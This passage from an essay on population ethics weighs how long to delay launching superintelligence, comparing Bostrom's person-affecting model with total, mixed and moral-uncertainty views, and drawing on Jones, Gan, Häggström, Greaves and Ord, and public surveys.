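The safety gain needed to justify a delay varies widely between people. For a woman of eighty with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, a year's delay must add 3.9 percentage points of safety to be worthwhile. In the case above it adds about two, so she should want the launch now. For a man of forty with a 0.2 per cent chance of dying each year, it must add only 0.09 points. If his yearly risk of death rises by 9 per cent a year, his best launch date is about 13 years away. A healthy twenty-year-old's risk of death is already as low as the treatments would make it, so for now she loses nothing by waiting except any improvement in her quality of life.

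Bostrom says that people who are poor or miserable should also generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. So giving extra weight to the worse off would bring the best date forward. The argument also holds for poor countries. Their populations are younger, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

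Giving extra weight to the worse off means the launch should come sooner if they are the old, who have the fewest years left, and later if they are the young, who have lived the fewest years.

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at thirty, and there is only one dose of a medicine that would let either live to fifty. He doesn't think the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which would make the two claims equal. In rich countries, he thinks, this measure gives the young somewhat less weight, because they can expect to live longer than people who are now about eighty, thanks to decades of medical progress. High infant mortality makes the effect less clear in poor countries.

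People also care about one another. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### Binder and Jones

The rule used above for the total view comes from an earlier model. According to Bostrom, Binder (2021) weighs the risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of extinction. Bostrom's rule for existing people is nearly the same, but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead.

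Binder also considers people who care mainly about their own survival. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war that superintelligence would prevent. If safety research reduces the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, that government should launch once the risk is below 8.7 per cent. Humanity as a whole, facing a yearly danger of 0.1 per cent, should wait until the risk is below 0.9 per cent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 5 per cent could then make the world less safe, because the government might launch when it would otherwise have waited.

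Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) models how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In its simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from another year then equals the gain. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

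The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. A common alternative assumption is that welfare has an upper limit, however rich people become. In that case, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly extinction risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use AI at all on either assumption.

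Longer lives make much larger risks acceptable, even if welfare has a ceiling. Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live. In slides from August 2025, Jones puts the acceptable risk at about 25 per cent if AI halves mortality and at 2 per cent or less if it doesn't. The person-affecting case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mainly on whether AI extends life, because greater wealth alone doesn't justify much danger unless the value of extra wealth falls slowly as people get richer.

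Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model, in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, to include economic growth without AI and pauses for safety work. The case for accepting high risks is weaker if people can also get richer without AI. This resembles the objection that Bostrom neglects other ways of extending life.

Spending can also make AI safer, without delay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI's development as given and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In the main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years,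 which would cut the risk to 0.67 per cent.

That figure gives no weight to future generations. Giving them modest weight raises it to 29.5 per cent. Jones also varies the uncertain quantities over ten million simulations, again counting only people alive now. The average is then 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations it is best to spend nothing because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

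The reduction Jones describes, a third of a percentage point, would justify only a short delay. With a risk of 1 per cent and long lives at stake, existing people should accept a delay of about seven weeks at Bostrom's death rate, or six months at the real one. A person-affecting view can support very large spending on safety and still reject a long delay, because people keep dying during it.

### The number nobody has measured

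To judge whether a year of delay would reach the break-even, we need to know how much safety research reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured this. Gan models a company that can delay each stage of AI development by up to a year while it builds up safety knowledge. In one scenario, delaying leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

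A fall of that size would be worth the wait on every view discussed here. But the scenario's figures are judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Much of the improvement comes from moving computing power into safety research, so a year in which developers only slowed down would reduce risk by less. If research removed only 1 per cent of a 20 per cent risk each year, a year's delay would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. That is too little to justify the delay for existing people on average, but more than enough on the total view.

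Gan also distinguishes the danger of having a powerful system in use, which grows with time, from the danger of building a stronger one. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged unless researchers learn something in the meantime. A pause *before* deployment, like the one Bostrom favours, avoids at least some of the first danger.

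### Preferences and consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out most of what people want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to a thousand. Many of them also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom's remarks about grandparents and grandchildren do not cover this, because they concern only people already alive.

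This objection is serious even on a person-affecting view, since extinction can be bad for people who want humanity to continue. In discussing the paper, Bostrom has agreed that people have this preference, but he thinks it belongs in a separate analysis.

Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He considers it a kind of paternalism to say that people would prefer the gamble if they understood their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when the gamble could kill everyone. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely what one moral view implies.

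Bostrom defends studying one view at a time and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That answers the charge that he recommends a launch, but not the demand for consent, because a launch could be best for people on average and still be wrong to impose on them. Consent helps less in choosing between two later dates if a majority would accept either. An eighty-year-old might vote for the earlier date and her grandson for the later one, so the result would depend on how many people there were of each age.

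### A gamble for everyone, or certain death for some

Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this is just as good as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the first option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second is worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

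Bostrom replied that he never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and he built the later models because the calculation leaves so much out. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The killing would also be certain to leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

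The first reply corrects a misreading, but the objection also applies to the later models at lower risks. In the worked case with Bostrom's death rate, the best launch for people alive today carries a risk of 18.6 per cent. By expected years alone, that is as bad as killing 1.5 billion people for certain. The second reply is stronger, but it appeals to a moral difference between acts, which an axiology leaves out. The third would make the certain deaths worse than the gamble, though someone who cares about humanity's survival could still consider the gamble worse.

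The objection also shows that a little concern for the future can move the launch date by years. If existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months, even at Bostrom's high death rate. The risk at launch would then be 6.4 per cent instead of 18.6 per cent.

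## Giving weight to both views

Few people hold either view in its pure form. Most would mind if a cure came a year too late for their mother, or if humanity died out after their own death. Someone who cares about both can adopt a single theory that adds the two concerns together, while someone unsure which theory is right needs a way to decide despite that uncertainty.

### Adding the two together

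A *mixed axiology* has one term for people who already exist and another for everyone else. In a simple version, the value of an outcome is

welfare of people alive now + λ × welfare of people not yet born,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 this is presentism, and at 1 it is the total view. In between, it avoids some of what people dislike about each. If λ is 10 per cent, newcomers who take the places of group 1 make up for only a tenth of the loss, yet extinction is still bad partly because of the good lives that would have followed.

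The difficulty is the size of the second term. If everyone alive today had 1,400 more years, they would live about 11.6 trillion years between them. Call this *P*, and let *F* be the number of years that people not yet born would live if no catastrophe happened. With a 20 per cent risk and today's death rate, a year's delay has to remove about 0.54 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile for existing people. On the mixed view, the same reduction also protects later lives, so the break-even falls to about

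0.54 / (1 + λ*F*/*P*).

This leaves out the later lives that the delay itself prevents, which matter only in the last row of the table.

| The future without a catastrophe | *F*, in years of life | Weight at which later people matter as much as everyone now alive | Break-even at a weight of 1%, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people on Earth for 10,000 years | 10¹⁴ | 12% | 0.49 |
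| The same for a million years | 10¹⁶ | 0.12% | 0.06 |
| The same for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 860,000 | 0.00006 |
| Bostrom's settled supercluster for a billion years | 10³² | 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00000008 |

If humanity lasts a million years on Earth, giving the total view a 1 per cent weight cuts the break-even to about a tenth of what it was. In the last row, the mixed view gives practically the same result as the total view.

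Choosing a smaller weight doesn't do much to stop the second term from dominating. Suppose someone counts a later life for only a millionth of a present one, and thinks people have only a one-in-a-million chance of ever filling the supercluster. The second term still has an expected value of 10²⁰ years, over eight million times *P*.

A cap works better. The second term of a mixed axiology could have a ceiling, like the one in variable-value views. If all future generations together could never count for more than *c* times what existing people stand to gain, the break-even could never fall below

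0.54 / (1 + *c*).

That is 0.27 points a year when *c* is 1 and 0.05 when *c* is 10, no matter how many galaxies people might settle, so the interests of existing people always carry real weight in the decision.

The cap creates problems of its own. Once the future's value is close to the cap, it hardly matters whether humanity lasts another million years or another billion. If the cap also applies to misery, the trillionth miserable life counts for almost nothing. If it applies only to happiness, the misery in a large enough future will outweigh everything good in it. There is also no obvious reason to set the cap at one level rather than another, so a person could choose *c* to fit the launch date they already wanted.

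### Maximising expected value across theories

Someone might think that one of the two theories is correct, rather than a mix of both, but not know which. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. One response is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. But someone choosing among many theories may have only 10 per cent confidence in the most likely one, and following it could then mean doing something they are 90 per cent sure is much worse than the alternative.

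Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. People lock their bicycles even though a thief would probably not come by that day, because turning a key is much less trouble than losing a bicycle. They similarly suggest multiplying an option's value under each theory by one's confidence in that theory, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. A theory that someone thinks unlikely can then determine the choice if the stakes under that theory are high enough.

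In their main example, present people can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity survives, it will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million lives, and it saves 700 million in expectation. The net benefit on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the person-affecting theory. So anyone whose confidence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent of their confidence in the person-affecting theory should make the sacrifice. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of benefit to loss is 100 million to one.

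To apply the same method to AI, suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in presentism and 1 per cent confident in the total view. Both theories count the welfare of existing people, so it enters the sum in full. Only the total view counts the welfare of later people, so it enters at 1 per cent. This is the same sum as in a mixed axiology with λ at 1 per cent, so the last column of the table applies again. A person who is almost sure that later lives don't matter should still act, in most of those futures, as though they mattered more than everyone now alive.

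Greaves and Ord find that the total view outweighs the average, variable-value and person-affecting views in this way if the population at stake is large enough. Critical-level views are an exception because they also give each extra person the same weight as the last, though they count an extra life as good only if its wellbeing exceeds a threshold. Splitting confidence among several such views works like holding a single view whose threshold is their average, weighted by confidence. The total view's threshold is zero, so if future people would have 100 good years each, a person divided between the total view and a view with a threshold of 120 good years would need more than five-sixths confidence in the second view before a larger future counted as worse.

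Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the method. Greaves and Ord accept that this isn't unreasonable, and that tiny chances of vast gains raise the problem of fanaticism here too. But they think confidence in the total view is small without being absurdly small, like the risks people insure their homes against. Given how hard it is to find a better theory, they think an honest inquirer should give the total and critical-level views at least 1 per cent confidence. That is a good answer for a future on Earth, but it is less convincing for the last row of the table, where the total view would still prevail at a confidence of one in a trillion.

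### Comparing units of value

The calculation also assumes that a unit of value on one theory is worth the same as a unit on another. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations. Population A has four people with a welfare of 50 each, and B has sixteen people with 25 each. A is better by 25 on the average view, while B is better by 200 on the total view. Someone who divides their confidence equally between the two views would therefore choose B. But the average view doesn't fix the size of its unit. Multiplying all its values by a million would leave its ranking of populations unchanged, yet the same person would then choose A.

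We can match the units of presentism and the total view in a natural way. Under both theories, another year of life is good for someone already alive, so we can give that year the same value in each. The theories then differ only about people not yet born. Greaves and Ord use this method in their examples.

A presentist could reply that existing people matter more on their theory than on total utilitarianism. If they matter 100 times as much, then with 1 per cent confidence in the total view and a million-year future on Earth, the break-even goes back up from 0.06 points to 0.49. But it is hard to justify choosing 100 rather than 2 or 10,000.

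Another method rescales the theories, regardless of their content, so that each has the same spread between its best and worst options. If the only options are launching now and waiting, the stakes become equal, and the method favors the option preferred by the theory one has more confidence in. If the comparison covers everything anyone could ever do, the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Greaves and Ord conclude that the total view might or might not dominate real decisions on this approach.

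### A parliament of theories

Comparing units is unnecessary if theories share influence in some other way. Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The delegates bargain, and one then does what the parliament decides. Bostrom described this metaphor, which he and Ord had arrived at, as somewhat vague and not exactly correct, but roughly right.

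In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea and recommend *proportional chances voting*, a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under majority rule, a group with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore everyone else. With the lottery, even a small group's preferred option could win, so the other groups have a reason to offer that group a deal.

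The earlier example assumed a 20 per cent risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year, and other existential risks of 0.1 per cent a year. The best wait was about eight years for existing people and about 29 years on the total view. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident in presentism and 30 per cent confident in the total view. They would wait about eight years if they followed the theory they think likelier, but close to 29 if they maximised expected value and the future is as large as Bostrom thinks.

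In the parliament, a vote without a deal gives a 70 per cent chance of the eight-year wait and a 30 per cent chance of the 29-year one. Both groups of delegates can do better by agreeing on a single date. In this model, the presentists would accept any wait of up to about eighteen and a half years instead of the vote, and the total utilitarians would accept any wait longer than about ten and a half. They might settle on twelve years, when the risk from AI would be 5.6 per cent.

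The range comes from arithmetic, but where the two groups would settle within it depends on how they bargain. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes the idea more precise. When only two actions are possible, one standard solution in bargaining theory does not depend on how much each side has at stake. With more options, each group can give way on what matters less to it. For example, total utilitarians might accept an earlier launch in return for much more spending on safety, which presentists have reason to want anyway.

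The parliament prevents the size of the future from outweighing the interests of existing people, but only by limiting how much that size can count. If the total view is correct, the difference between 12 and 29 years matters more than everything presentists care about. The outcome also depends on which issues are on the agenda, and few people would want a lottery to decide when to launch superintelligence if the bargaining failed.

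### Bostrom's caucus and his critics

Bostrom uses the parliament to defend his 2026 paper, which examines the person-affecting view. He thinks this view may be one part of a more complicated truth, or one caucus in the parliament, and that the best way to study a complicated subject is to examine its parts one at a time. He doesn't claim that the view is correct or that it is his considered position. His earlier papers examined the impersonal view in the same way.

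One critic thinks this part is hardly worth isolating. He compares it to working out what someone should do if they wanted to stay alive and didn't care whom they killed. If earlier generations had reasoned like this, he argues, they would have gambled everything on the slightest hope of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. He also complains that Bostrom often drops the qualification "if only existing people count", such as when Bostrom writes that surgery is the right analogy for developing superintelligence.

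The comparison with a killer is unfair, because a person-affecting view gives every living person equal weight and is not selfish. The complaint about wording is more reasonable, because the conclusions of one moral view shouldn't be presented as an overall verdict, and readers who miss the qualification could take the launch dates as advice.

The two also disagree about what governments value. Bostrom says that governments act much more like someone trying to benefit current citizens than someone trying to benefit all possible people equally. He notes that they spend far more on services for the living than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and that they leave large debts to their successors. The critic answers that governments do plan for climate and nuclear waste well beyond the lives of today's voters. He thinks almost any politician would be horrified to hear that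 everyone had become infertile, even if everyone alive would live happily until they died. Both can be right, since governments can give later people less weight than current citizens and still give them some.

Others give the person-affecting view some weight but think, like Häggström, that it should also count what existing people want for their children and for humanity.

Some who give existing people substantial weight reach the opposite conclusion to Bostrom's critics and favour faster development, with adequate safety measures. Like those who raise the objection about AI successors, they think the distant effects of delay are too uncertain to outweigh the fairly clear benefits to people alive now. They also reject any theory on which the interests of 10²³ possible people make those of everyone now alive negligible.

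This position requires more than uncertainty about whether human survival would make the future better or worse. The two possibilities must balance almost exactly, or there must be some limit on how much the distant future can count. Otherwise, even slightly more confidence that survival would make the future better, multiplied by the size of that future, gives an enormous expected value. The complaint about rounding errors suggests that the position's defenders want a limit, and a cap or a parliament would provide one.

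### One per cent or a tenth of one per cent

In an online exchange in 2025, a defender of faster development and a critic tried to estimate the trade-off that common sense would support. The critic thought a year's delay was worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. The defender thought the figure was closer to 1 point.

The critic started from the fraction of people who die each year, about 0.7 per cent, and argued that common sense would support a lower figure. Most people don't think it is terrible to die after a long and healthy life. They care much more about their children growing up, and about humanity continuing for at least a few more generations, than about defeating ageing. He also tried to infer a figure from how people behave. Americans in their thirties have about a 0.25 per cent chance of dying each year, and he halved this to allow for people's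 special concern for children, which gave roughly 0.1 per cent.

The defender noted that societies spend vast sums on health care and medical research but very little on preventing existential catastrophe. Governments also borrow heavily, people save little, and birth rates are falling, none of which suggests much concern for posterity. When the critic answered that research on ageing receives even less money than catastrophic risk, the defender replied that much ordinary medicine is about ageing. Campaigns against smoking, for example, slow the damage that builds up in people's lungs as they age. He predicted that people would pay a great deal for an effective treatment for ageing. The critic partly accepted this, but still thought most people would give five to ten times as much weight to the death of a child or young adult as to an old person's chance to live to 130.

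They also considered whether any government would knowingly accept a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction to get AI a year earlier. One suggestion was that society would tolerate only about 0.01 per cent. The critic doubted that governments were that careful, since they already tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons. He added that people may judge a risk they create by speeding up AI more harshly than an equal risk they could have removed by slowing it down but didn't.

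The figure of 1 point is hard to justify by counting deaths. Even if AI were almost perfectly safe, existing people would lose only about 0.7 per cent of the long lives at stake through a year's delay. The figure would reach 1 point only if AI also made life considerably better in other ways. The figure of 0.1 is easier to explain. A mixed axiology produces it if the future on Earth lasts a million years and later lives count for about half a per cent as much as present ones, although the critic was thinking of children and grandchildren, not of people a million years away.

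Their disagreement about facts was probably more important. The critic thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk started at 20 per cent, it would fall by an average of two percentage points a year, which is enough to justify the delay on either figure. The defender doubted that any delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, which might not be enough on either figure. The choice between 1 and 0.1 matters only if a year of delay reduces the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

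### What people say when asked

Spending and birth rates are indirect evidence, because people have many reasons for having fewer children or voting for lower taxes. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States directly. Their survey used a version of Parfit's question about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

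Fewer than a quarter of the British participants who got the plain question chose the second difference, which would mean that extinction is uniquely bad. Taken literally, the majority's answer limits how much they value the future. In a population of 8.2 billion, the smaller catastrophe kills about 6.6 billion people, and extinction also kills the remaining 1.6 billion and prevents all later generations. Anyone who thinks the first difference is greater must value those generations at less than about five billion present lives. On the capped view, that would put *c* at about 0.6 and the break-even at no less than a third of a point a year.

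But participants probably weren't thinking about it this way. The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to about half when they were told to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they were told that survivors would have a very long and far better future. That last version seems closest to the choice about AI, since people who want AI soon expect it to make life far better.

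*Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments, with nearly 5,800 participants, that tested Narveson's slogan among other ideas. Participants thought it was good to create a happy person and bad to create an unhappy one, so they were not neutral about creating new lives. They cared about both total and average welfare, and some of their answers were strange. For example, they preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than average. Their preference for greater total welfare became stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect.

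These results are evidence against the public holding a strict person-affecting view. But we can't infer from people's judgment that a new happy life is good how many such lives would outweigh the death of someone who already exists, which is the weight a mixed axiology requires.

Polls on AI are closer to the policy choice. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI's development, while 9 per cent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. But the question left out what people might lose by waiting. Someone who would accept slower progress to protect their data might answer differently if the delay could mean their mother missed out on a cure.
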